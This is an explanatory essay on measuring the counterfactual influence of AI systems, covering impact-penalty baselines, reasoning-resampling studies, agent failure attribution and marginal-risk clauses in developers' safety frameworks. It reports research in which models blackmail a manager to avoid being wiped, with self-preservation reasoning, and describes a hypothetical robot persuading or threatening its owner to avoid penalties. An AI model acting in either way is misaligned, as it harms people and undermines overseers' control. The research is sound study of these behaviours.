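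If the robot never acts, the owner still paints the door, so the robot loses no points for the painted door. But the seedling dies in this baseline, so the robot can bring the world closer to the baseline by killing the seedling, which is known as the offsetting problem. The same incentive does some good here, since it gives the robot a reason to close the valve.

If the robot is inactive only from noon, it has no reason to repaint the door or kill the seedling. However, the flood is part of the baseline, so preventing it by closing the valve would count as a change.

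In symbols, let s₀ be the state at the start and sₜ the state now, after t steps. Let N(s, k) be the state that follows from s if the agent does nothing for k steps. The baseline state k steps from now is then one of

- s₀, for the initial state
- N(s₀, t + k), for an agent that never acts
- N(sₜ, k), for an agent that does nothing from now on.

The penalty should have discouraged the robot from opening the valve at 10:00, but the floor was still dry a minute later, so a comparison at that moment would have shown almost no difference. As a remedy, Naiff and Goel describe predicting what happens if the agent takes the action and then does nothing, and comparing that with what happens if it does nothing at all. The prediction has to extend far enough ahead to include the flood.

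This remedy can attribute harm to an action even when the agent was about to prevent that harm. If the robot had planned to close the valve at 10:30, the predicted result of "open the valve and then do nothing" would still be a flood. The robot could avoid this by choosing a whole plan for the next few hours and comparing it with inaction over the same period. This brings back offsetting within that period, but Naiff and Goel think such offsetting is often desirable. For example, a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it again. Reversing a change from long ago is more dangerous, because people may have made decisions that depend on it.

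### Other people's responses

Researchers call an agent "clingy" if it limits its own effects and also stops other people from having effects. For example, a robot that prevents its owner from painting her door is clingy. A baseline in which the robot never acts removes the incentive to stop her if she would have painted the door anyway, but not if she was responding to the robot.

Suppose she painted the door green only because the old paint looked shabby after the robot tidied the greenhouse. If the robot had done nothing, the door would have stayed white, so the green door counts as the robot's effect. The robot again has a reason to stop her.

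The designers could instead hold her choice fixed, so that she paints the door in the baseline too. The robot would then lose no points for anything she decided to do. But it could avoid a penalty by persuading or threatening her into doing something it would have lost points for doing itself. To prevent both problems, the designers have to distinguish acceptable influence on people from manipulation, which they can't do by choosing a divergence point.

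### One act or the whole policy

The −50 for S's error comes from changing one act while keeping S's policy fixed. Changing the policy would also change what S does in every similar situation. Removing the outdated manuals from S's training data changed the policy, and gave an influence of −26 because the actual policy was better than the alternative in every month except the one with the error.

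The difference is larger when many copies of a system run the same policy. Suppose 1,000 copies of S each advise a different customer to withdraw money from the same fund, which collapses if more than 500 customers withdraw. Changing any one copy's advice leaves 999 withdrawals, so the fund still collapses. If the policy had been different, nobody would have withdrawn and the fund would have survived. The collapse is overdetermined, so an investigator who checked one conversation at a time would conclude that S had nothing to do with it.

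A policy can also affect outcomes when there is no act to change. A bank's fraud filter may block nothing for a month because thieves know how it works and don't attempt fraud. Without the filter's policy, they would have stolen money.

The right comparison depends on what someone could have done differently. Developers deciding whether to retrain S can't change a single future act, so they need to compare policies. Comparing acts is more useful for working out what a particular customer lost.

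### Keeping the luck of the actual run

Chance still affects what happens after the analyst replaces the decision. A simulation can reuse the random noise from the actual run, which holds the actual luck fixed, as most people do with Morgenbesser's coin.

Suppose an AI chooses treatment A, which cures 20% of patients, instead of treatment B, which cures 40%. The patient isn't cured. A new simulation with treatment B gives a 40% chance of a cure, but it doesn't account for A having failed for this patient. If B would cure everyone A cures and some others, then it would cure 20 of every 80 patients whom A fails, so this patient's chance is 25%.

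That answer depends on an assumption about how the two treatments are related. If B cures only patients whom A fails, it would cure 40 of those 80, and the chance would be 50%. We can't distinguish these possibilities with a trial that gives each patient one treatment, because both produce cure rates of 20% and 40%. So even someone who knows every probability may not know what would have happened to this patient.

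Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, study a widely used way of making this assumption. A Markov decision process is a model in which the chances of each next state depend only on the present state and the action. Each possible next state s receives a random bonus Gₛ, and the next state is the one with the highest value of

log P(s | present state, action) + Gₛ.

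To imagine a different action, the analyst draws many sets of bonuses, keeps those that reproduce the actual run, and applies them to the new action. The actual outcome then still occurs unless the new action makes some other outcome relatively more likely. In the two-treatment example, this method gives 25%.

Kazemi and colleagues prove that the actual run can stop providing any information. This happens when none of the next states possible in the imagined situation was possible in the actual one. Those states could not have occurred in the actual run whatever their bonuses were, so the run provides no evidence about those bonuses, and the imagined probabilities are the same as in a new simulation. For example, once a robot has moved to the opposite corner of a grid, the record of its actual moves no longer helps to predict its next square.

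One proposal restricts imagined histories so that the actual run stays relevant. From each point in an imagined history, it must be possible to reach, within k steps, a step where the actual run is informative again, so a larger k allows more freedom. In one test, an agent on a 4 × 4 grid had fallen into a dangerous square at step 3. For k up to 6, the method found no improvement, because every permitted path led back to the danger. At k = 7, it found a path with the best possible value.

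In another test, an epidemic began with one infected person among ten, and the agent did nothing for seven steps. The best response was to vaccinate the infected person immediately, which in this model removes them from the population and ends the epidemic. The method found that solution only after Kazemi and colleagues dropped the restriction.

The restriction may be useful for finding lessons in a particular run, but it seems wrong for measuring influence. If a different decision would have led to an unfamiliar situation, the baseline should include that situation. The analyst should then say that the figure rests on general knowledge of such situations rather than on the record of this run.

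The result also depends on how the modeller describes the states. In Morgenbesser's example, "declined, heads" and "accepted, heads" are different states. No state that can follow declining can also follow accepting, so the method would treat the coin as if somebody had tossed it again. The modeller can avoid this by giving the coin its own variable.

### Replaying a run on a computer

Even with a complete simulator, an experimenter can easily lose the actual run's random outcomes by accident. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states from a test environment for AI agents where tools fail at random. They restored each state five times and continued from it, using a fixed program instead of an AI model to choose the actions.

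The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not record the run's position in its sequence of random numbers. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also restored that position, every copy matched the original.

An engineer who compared only the copies would have missed the mismatch. Comparing the final scores would not have revealed it either, because they were the same in every case. It is therefore unclear how often such mismatches would change the conclusion of a study with a real AI model. If the model runs on another company's servers, an exact replay may be impossible. The analyst then has to run both versions many times and compare the range of results.

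### Resampling a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and each sentence can be treated as a small decision. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measured a sentence's influence by going back to it and letting the model continue from there 100 times. The study used ten difficult maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect piece of reasoning for each.

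Simply generating a sentence again often produces the same idea in different words. The researchers therefore kept only the continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning. They defined the importance of a sentence as

D( answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after the original sentence ),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero when they are the same. If there are two possible answers, and the original sentence raises the chance of the right one from 50% to 90%, the importance is about 0.51.

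In one problem, the model had to find how many bits (binary digits) the base-16 number 66666 has when written in binary. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. In its thirteenth sentence, the model began to convert the number to decimal, and its chance of reaching the correct answer rose sharply.

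An older method stops the model at each sentence and forces it to answer immediately. This misses the importance of the thirteenth sentence, because the model hasn't yet done the calculation that the sentence starts. By that method, calculations seemed to matter most. When the model could continue reasoning, sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more. Both methods intervene at the same sentence, but only one lets the model keep reasoning afterwards.

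### Steps that come back

Removing a sentence from a model's reasoning can make an important idea appear to have little influence, because the model may write the same idea again a few lines later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared, and counted how many attempts this took.

They tested four models in a scenario that Anthropic designed. The model acts as an email assistant at a fictional company and learns that a manager will wipe it at 5 pm and that he is having an affair. For each model, they took 20 examples of reasoning that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence.

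Sentences about self-preservation, such as a statement that the model's survival comes first, disappeared after about one to four attempts, fewer than any other type. Their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, even when the idea never returned. With two equally likely outcomes, that would be a shift of roughly two to four percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan had more influence. The simpler measure, which lets ideas return, showed little difference between the types.

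For plans, the measure may exaggerate the effect of removing the original sentence, because it keeps only continuations in which the model never again mentions threatening the manager. A model that has dropped the idea is unlikely to threaten him, whatever led it to do so.

The self-preservation result is harder to explain this way, but it concerns only what the models wrote. A model could be disposed to protect itself without saying so in any particular sentence. Macar and colleagues likewise call their finding suggestive rather than definitive evidence about whether the models were preserving themselves.

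The effect of replacing a sentence depended on where the replacement came from. Some replacements were handwritten or borrowed from other reasoning. Others were sentences the model itself produced at that point, chosen because they expressed, for example, doubt or an ethical concern. Handwritten and borrowed sentences had effects close to zero on the rate of blackmail, whereas some of the model's own sentences reduced it by up to 100%. The model often ignored or quickly overwrote text that didn't fit its reasoning. A researcher who edits the reasoning by hand may therefore be measuring how the model reacts to an odd interruption.

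### Influence spread over many steps

Sometimes no single sentence accounts for much of the effect. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. They selected 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they took a piece of reasoning that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

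They then removed the hint from the question, gave the model the first few sentences of that reasoning, and let it finish 100 times. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they included more of the reasoning, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had affected many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to check a step. Across the examples, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

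In such a case, an investigator may not find a single sentence where the reasoning went wrong. Changing any one sentence would have a small effect, but removing the hint before the reasoning starts would change the answer much more often.

A sentence can also predict the result while barely influencing it. When a model assessed job applications, sentences like "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time, but writing them made almost no difference because the earlier reasoning had already settled the decision.

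### Finding the decisive error

When several AI agents work together and fail, their developers want to know which agent made the mistake and when. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error as one whose correction would turn the failure into a success. If there are several, they select the earliest. The counterfactual thus replaces the mistaken action with a correct one, like the best setting in the case of S.

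Their definition is ambiguous because it also adjusts later actions "accordingly to ensure correctness". Suppose one agent reads the wrong web page at step 3, and another makes an arithmetic mistake at step 8. Each mistake is enough to ruin the answer. If correcting one mistake leaves the other in place, the task still fails, so there is no decisive error. But if correcting step 3 also corrects everything after it, step 3 is decisive. On that reading, the definition tends to select the first mistake that the agents could have recovered from.

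Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a dataset of 184 tasks, from the failures of 127 systems. Three experts read the logs to identify the decisive errors, which took them 84 hours in total. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers and settled disagreements by discussion. They did not rerun the systems to check whether correcting those errors would have worked.

Language models then searched the logs for the same errors. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. Reading the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent, while reading it step by step usually worked best for finding the step. For the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy on the step was close to zero. The models tested included GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, so the scores are weak evidence of what newer models can do. More importantly, a higher score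 would show only closer agreement with the experts, whose own answers nobody had tested.

A later dataset, Who&When Pro, starts from successful runs instead. According to *ReCast* (2026), researchers inserted one controlled error into each run and kept the run only if it then failed. This produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. The labels are much better supported, but because every original run succeeded, the dataset excludes cases where two independent mistakes were already present and either was enough to cause failure.

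*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead replaces a step with a new sample from the same agent's policy and measures how the chances of success change. This is like letting S choose again, so it may give a low score to a mistake that the agent would nearly always repeat. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the paper validates the method only on two artificial examples with known right answers.

### Changing the mistake or the memory of it

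The divergence can come just before a mistake or some time after it. Suppose a coding agent deletes an important file at step 5 and fails at step 20. If history diverges just before step 5, the file survives and the agent remembers nothing unusual. If an analyst edits the log at step 10, the agent no longer sees the mistake, but the file is still missing.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp explain that editing the log measures how the agent responds to what it sees, given the actual state of the world. To measure the mistake's total effect, the analyst must instead go back to before the mistake or repair both the log and the world. The agent may also never encounter a clean log combined with a missing file in practice.

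The state of the world can matter a lot. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a test in which coding agents had to fix a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each came with a correct version of the software, but 36.5% when they had to continue from the results of earlier repairs.

In many studies of failed agents, a person or a model reads the log and names the cause, without changing anything in the run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that this can't distinguish a cause from something that accompanied the failure. They want researchers to test such explanations by restoring the run, changing only the suspected cause, and continuing. This seems right for claims about individual failures, though reading logs is still an easy way to decide what to test.

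### Information the model did not need

The same kind of test can show whether a piece of information changed a model's answer. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave models questions with a suggested answer, then asked each question four times without the suggestion. When a model had given the suggested answer, they counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave that answer in at most one of the four repeats, and as non-influential if it did so in at least three. They left out cases where it did so in two.

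A suggestion has no influence if the model would have given the suggested answer anyway. Zhou and colleagues argue that users need to distinguish this case from one in which the suggestion changed the answer. A model's agreement provides some independent support if it would have given the answer anyway, but adds no evidence if it agrees only because the user suggested the answer.

The researchers asked eleven leading models which information their answers depended on. Nine acknowledged an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71%, but also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. They scored each model by averaging its accuracy on influential and non-influential suggestions, so guessing would score 0.50. The scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.66.

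Four smaller models scored between 0.49 and 0.80 on one set of questions before training on examples labelled by the removal test, and between 0.85 and 0.90 afterwards. Training on users' suggestions alone made one of these models worse at acknowledging other sources, such as search tools.

Zhou and colleagues note that "non-influential" information may still reinforce an answer inside the model without changing it. A suggestion that makes the model give some third answer also counts as non-influential, because their definition of influence covers only answers that match the suggestion.

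The removal test can also miss the influence of redundant sources, as it does with duplicated training documents. If a user and a search tool give a model the same answer, and either alone would have led the model to accept it, the test classifies both as non-influential.

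## What if someone else would have built a similar system?

If a rival would have released an equally good system a week after S, then without S the world would have lacked such a system for a week. That is a small loss, even if millions of people went on to use S for years. The influence of S therefore depends on when its replacement would have come and how good it would have been. AI developers use the same reasoning when they decide how carefully to guard a dangerous model.

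### Delay and difference in quality

A short formula keeps the timing and the quality of the replacement apart. Suppose S is in use for T months and yields s units of benefit a month. Without it, customers would have waited d months for a rival that yields r units a month. If S also made an error that cost e units, then

influence of S = s × d + (s − r) × (T − d) − e.

During the d months of delay, customers would have had nothing, so all of S's benefit counts. After that, they would have had the rival, so only S's advantage over the rival counts.

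For S, s is 100, r is 90, T is 12 and e is 50. If nobody conceives S, the rival arrives in month 20, two months after the actual release of S, and the influence is

100 × 2 + 10 × 10 − 50 = 200 + 100 − 50 = 250.

If the developers withhold the finished system, the rival arrives in month 24, and the influence is

100 × 6 + 10 × 6 − 50 = 600 + 60 − 50 = 610.

The replacement effect is the part of S's effect that the rival would have produced anyway. It is 900 units if nobody conceives S and 540 if the developers withhold S.

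The formula also applies if we count for longer than twelve months. Suppose S stays in use for ten years and the rival never catches up. Delay still contributes only 200 or 600 units, but the ten-unit advantage now contributes more than 1,100 in either case, so a small lasting advantage eventually matters more than an early start. If the rival were exactly as good as S, the influence would stay at 150 or 550 however long we counted.

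The rival could also be better than S. Suppose it would have yielded 110 units a month from month 20, but in the actual world customers stay with S because switching is a nuisance. By month 30 the influence of S is 200 − 100 − 50 = +50, and it keeps falling by ten units a month because customers are using S instead of the better rival. It reaches zero at month 35 and is negative after that.

So far we have assumed that the rival makes no errors, which overstates how well it would do. If it had a 50% chance of making an error that lost 50 units, both baselines would fall by 25 and both influence figures would rise by 25.

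An analyst who doesn't know when the rival would have arrived should calculate the baseline for each possible date and average those baselines, rather than average the dates. Suppose that without the project the rival had an even chance of arriving in month 20 or month 40. The average date is month 30, which is when the counting stops, so using it gives a baseline of zero and an influence of +1,150. But a rival that arrived in month 20 would have produced 900 units before month 30, and one that arrived in month 40 would have produced none, so the expected baseline is 450 and the influence is +700.

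### Slowing rivals down or setting them off

The delay d depends on the divergence point. It is two months if nobody conceives S, but six if the developers withhold it, because by then the project has already slowed the rival down.

A project can instead prompt a rival to start sooner. Suppose the rival's founders started work in month 6 only because they had heard about S. If nobody had conceived S, they would have started later and finished in month 28. The early divergence then removes most of the rival's contribution as well as S, so it gives the larger figure.

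| How S affected the rival | What is different | Rival arrives in month | From delay | From quality | Influence after the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project took its people and money | Nobody conceives S | 20 | 200 | 100 | +250 |
| The project took its people and money | The developers withhold S | 24 | 600 | 60 | +610 |
| News of the project set it off | Nobody conceives S | 28 | 1,000 | 20 | +970 |
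| News of the project set it off | The developers withhold S | 24 | 600 | 60 | +610 |
| The sales of S set it off | The developers withhold S | After 30 | 1,200 | 0 | +1,150 |

If S prompted the development of its rivals, the harm they do can also count toward its influence. Suppose the rival that started in month 6 has an accident in month 27 that lowers the actual total by 200 units, to 950. If nobody had conceived S, the rival would not have been running in month 27, so the baseline is still 180 and the influence of S falls from +970 to +770. If the developers had withheld S in month 18, the rival would have had its accident anyway, so the baseline also falls by 200 and the influence stays at +610.

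Real projects probably slow rivals down in some ways, by hiring engineers the rivals wanted, and speed them up in others, by showing investors that a product will sell. An analyst can use dates to get some idea of which effect was larger. A rival that raised its money before anyone outside the project had heard of S didn't need S to get started, though the release of S may still have sped it up.

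### Histories that return to their course

Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin's collection *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996) helped to establish methods for judging what might have happened in history. In that field, a second-order counterfactual, as the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow has used the term, is a claim that later events would have brought an altered history back towards its actual course. An example is the claim that another crisis would have started a European war by 1917 even if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived his visit to Sarajevo.

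The arrival of a rival in month 24 is also a return of this kind, but only a partial one. Customers again get nearly the benefit they would have had from S, but they still went six months without it. The rival may also have different owners, safeguards and prices, which could matter later.

The economic historian Robert Fogel made the best-known estimate of a replacement effect in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964). He imagined the United States in 1890 without railroads, with freight going by wagon, river and canal, and calculated how much more it would have cost to move the same goods. For agricultural goods, the extra cost came to less than 3% of the national product, and he thought new canals would have reduced it further. The main objection is that Fogel assumed the same goods would move between the same places, although without railroads people would have farmed and built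 factories elsewhere. In 2016, the economists Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck took some of this into account and estimated that removing the railroads would have cut the value of farmland by 60%, and that new canals could have done little to reduce that loss. The annual loss would still have been about 3% of the national product, not far above Fogel's figure. Both figures are best read as estimates for agriculture, because neither covers everything railroads did, such as carrying passengers.

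### How soon do similar AI systems follow?

Epoch AI, a research organisation, has measured how long open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, take to match the best closed models. In November 2024, it reported lags of 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks, it put the average lag at about three months. Leads over other closed models have also varied. OpenAI's GPT-4 and its updates topped Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook them in March 2024, about a year after GPT-4's release.

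These lags cover nearly the whole range of results for S. If the developers withhold S and the rival follows three months after the planned release, the influence of S is 300 + 90 − 50 = +340. With a five-month lag, it is +520. With a 22-month lag, the rival arrives too late to count, so the influence is +1,150.

An observed lag is also a flawed estimate of d because it measures how quickly others followed a leader that existed. They could read what its developers published, copy the design of its product and perhaps train their own models on its answers. If the developers had withheld the leading system, its followers would have had much less to copy and might have taken longer. If nobody had ever conceived it, they might also have had more engineers and computer chips, which would tend to shorten the delay. An observed lag is therefore better evidence of how long a lead lasts than of how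 long a similar system would have taken to appear without the leader.

Equal benchmark scores don't establish equal effects either. Suppose the rival gets the same score as S, and an analyst concludes that it would also have yielded 100 units a month. If the developers withhold S, the baseline is then 600 and the influence is +550. But perhaps the rival is hard to connect to customers' software, so many customers don't use it and it yields only 60 units a month. The baseline is then 360 and the influence is +790. Benchmarks also measure rare errors poorly, and one bad month can outweigh a small difference in average performance.

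Scores can be an even worse guide to a model's effects when the uses are dangerous, because those effects depend on who can use the model and whether anyone can withdraw it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a company can quickly withdraw a closed model by cutting off access, but can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded its weights (the parameters that make it up). A closed model and an open one with the same score therefore carry different risks. This section compares systems only by their effects, and whether they are similar enough to count as the same system is a separate question.

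### Marginal risk

Developers consider replacement mainly when they assess harm. A model's marginal risk is how much it raises risk above some baseline, while its absolute risk is the total. Marginal risk is therefore the equivalent of influence for harms, estimated in advance.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), says that marginal risk is usually easier to estimate than absolute risk. There is little evidence about absolute risk because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, but one can still compare what people achieve with and without a model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that developers should report the increase in risk as a number of cases or a change in probability, not as a percentage of the old risk. The same percentage increase means many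 more extra deaths for a common cause, like heart attacks, than for a rare one, like shark attacks.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 machine learning workshop paper, separates two baselines that developers often conflate. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the already available models that enable the most risk. Suppose a new model helps an amateur make a dangerous pathogen about as much as last year's models did. Its marginal risk is large relative to the pre-AI baseline but close to zero relative to the post-AI one.

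According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), some developers compare a model with human performance, and others with an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. These baselines imply histories that diverge from the actual one at very different times. A pre-AI baseline removes years of work by the whole industry, while a comparison with competitors' current models removes only the new release and keeps everything others have done, including anything they did because of the company's earlier releases.

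*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates how likely each step of a scenario would be without language models, using historical rates, incident reports and experts' judgement, and then estimates how much the models add. This suits cyberattacks, which people carried out long before language models existed. The paper notes that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no pre-AI baseline. Without the AI system there would be nothing to lose control of, so the marginal risk relative to a world without AI is the whole risk.

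### What the developers' frameworks allow

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle severe risks from their models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred in some way to risk relative to competitors. The most specific frameworks let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards.

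The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains the clearest example. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that a competitor has released a model with a dangerous capability and without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements for that capability. OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and must announce it publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's and share information to support that claim.

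That clause may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came near a critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, makes this comparison part of ordinary release decisions. When a model could help people do severe harm, for example with a cyberattack, Google DeepMind considers what other publicly available models can do and how well their developers guard them. It reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk.

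The framework's rules differ for models that could speed up AI research. The factors it lists for judging safeguards on the use of these models don't include whether similar models are available elsewhere. But Google DeepMind may still accept its protection against theft of the models' weights partly because it matches the protection others apply to similar models.

Anthropic has changed its wording most. Williams and colleagues trace the first version to September 2023, when Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments. From October 2024, it allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. It argued that its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

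Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, replaces that clause with a procedure. Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. If it finds that the industry as a whole is imposing a high absolute risk, and justifies going ahead partly by its own limited contribution to that risk, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to get governments to act. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the report, rather than only two executives.

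The same document uses an earlier baseline for a different purpose, which is to define a danger threshold. One of its thresholds is whether a well-funded team could use a model to develop a new chemical or biological weapon that would otherwise require a world-leading specialist. A footnote explains "otherwise" as, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Competitors' newer models therefore don't change whether a model has crossed the threshold, although they may affect what Anthropic does next.

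Meta's framework of February 2025 used an even stricter comparison. Williams and colleagues report that a model reached Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". If two models can each enable the same attack, removing just one would not prevent it, so on a literal reading neither is critical. This is the same overdetermination as with the copies of S that each gave the same bad advice. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the definition in practice.

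### The case for counting competitors

Safeguards take money and time, and they sometimes make a product less useful. If an attacker can easily use a competitor's unguarded model instead, a company that keeps its own safeguards may accept these drawbacks without preventing any attacks. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly argues that an open model adds little risk if it only replicates what is already cheap and accessible. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers safety frameworks most valuable for models that do more than match the effectiveness of existing tools.

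Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses to improve its safeguards and the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protection set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's worry that its old rules discouraged it from declaring that a model had passed a threshold, since doing so would trigger costly safeguards or a pause. On this view, a less rigid rule might lead Anthropic to report the danger more honestly. The change may also be smaller than it appears. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by one of the people responsible for the policy, argues that Anthropic could always revise its commitments, and had always said that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar ones.

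These arguments are strongest when competitors would behave the same way whatever the company did. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that takes into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but whether a risk is unavoidable depends on what the competitor has already done. If a competitor has already released the weights of a dangerous model, that part of the risk is beyond anyone's control. A competitor that is only planning a release might change its plans in response to a pause, a public warning or a new law.

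The case is weaker still when a company counts systems it only expects others to build. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to, so each company's forecast would help make the others' come true. OpenAI's clause avoids some of this problem by requiring confirmation that a competitor has already acted, whereas Anthropic's 2024 wording also covered a competitor that was about to pass a threshold.

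### When a second unguarded model adds risk

Suppose the chance of a serious attack is 1% a year if two companies both guard their models well, and 3% if either doesn't. Once one company has dropped its safeguards, the other can drop its own without raising the risk. After both have done so, neither can lower the risk alone, so each would correctly report a marginal risk of zero, even though restoring both companies' safeguards would bring the risk back down to 1%.

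Even that zero depends on attackers being able to switch freely between models. Williams and colleagues list several conditions for the total risk of deliberate misuse to stay the same when a company lowers its safeguards. Attackers must know about the competitor's unguarded model, be able to move to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can be more harmful in combination. An attacker might also use the best-known model, in which case weakening its safeguards raises the risk even if a more dangerous model exists elsewhere.

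Accidents work differently. If a chatbot gives one user in a million harmful medical advice, the number of victims depends on how many people use it, and a competitor's careless chatbot doesn't protect those users. Lowering safeguards would leave the total number of victims unchanged only if the same users would otherwise have gone to the competitor and received the same advice.

Williams and colleagues give the example of a risky model with a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event. Adding a second such model could double the probability. If the two risks are independent, the combined probability is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%. It would be lower if the same hidden flaw would make both models fail together, and higher if escaped models could help each other.

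Marginal risk is an awkward measure when the individual risks are larger, because each new project looks safer the more dangerous the industry already is. Suppose each of four projects has an independent 30% chance of causing the same catastrophe. The first project adds 30 percentage points of risk. The second adds 21, because in 30% of cases the catastrophe would have happened anyway. The third adds 14.7 and the fourth 10.3, for a total of 76%.

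To use such a clause properly, companies also have to know what a competitor's model can do, how well its developer guards it, and what would follow from a change in their own safeguards. Williams and colleagues note that this kind of assessment is hard even for a company's own models. Anthropic was still unsure whether Claude Opus 4 had passed the relevant threshold when it released the model with stricter protection in 2025. A competitor may keep its safeguards secret, and a company under commercial pressure has an incentive to believe that they are weak.

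### Many small increments

Suppose every company will release a model if it raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by no more than half a percentage point. Each new model, from any company, adds 0.2 points to the increase from existing models. Every release passes against a post-AI baseline, but the third fails against a pre-AI baseline because the total increase has reached 0.6 points. If every company uses the post-AI baseline, twenty releases add four points, eight times the limit, without any company breaking its rule.

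*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* raises this objection, and Williams and colleagues call the result a "boiling frog" dynamic. The objection applies even though each comparison is correct, because each one accepts all the earlier increases in risk as part of the background. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* is especially critical of companies that compare a new open-weight model with their own previous one, since they can't withdraw the earlier release if the total risk is too high.

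Standards can also fall suddenly if every company may relax its safeguards when a competitor does, because one careless company can then set the standard for the rest. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures by arguing that another airline had killed more passengers. They mention a looser precedent in biosecurity, where one more laboratory studying a virus that many others already study may add little risk, but those laboratories work under strict outside regulation.

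European transport regulators use a French principle known as GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the best existing ones. This prevents standards from falling, as they could if a new system only had to match the least careful competitor.

### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is for developers to specify their baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that they do this, be more open about what contributes to the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Comparing every release with both a pre-AI and a post-AI baseline would take little extra work and would show whether a model is harmless or only looks harmless next to its competitors. Anthropic has accepted part of this by committing to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if its own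 share of the risk is relatively small.

If every company followed OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the competitor, the one with the weakest safeguards could never lower them, because no competitor would have weaker ones. The others could still lower theirs to just above that level, so average protection might fall a long way. And a single company without such a rule could lower the minimum for everyone by weakening its own safeguards.

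Anthropic also makes some commitments that depend on having no close competitor. If it has or will soon have a model capable of automating AI research, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. This closely follows the logic of replacement, since a company far ahead of the rest can postpone a danger by pausing if nobody else would create it in the meantime.

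*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes basing the amount of testing for an open-weight model on how it compares with closed models. A model that surpasses the best closed ones would get the most intensive evaluation before release, an outside audit, and continuous monitoring afterwards, while one that only equals them would get standard evaluations. This makes sense for finding new dangers but leaves the increments problem in place unless somebody also tracks how far the best closed models have raised the risk.

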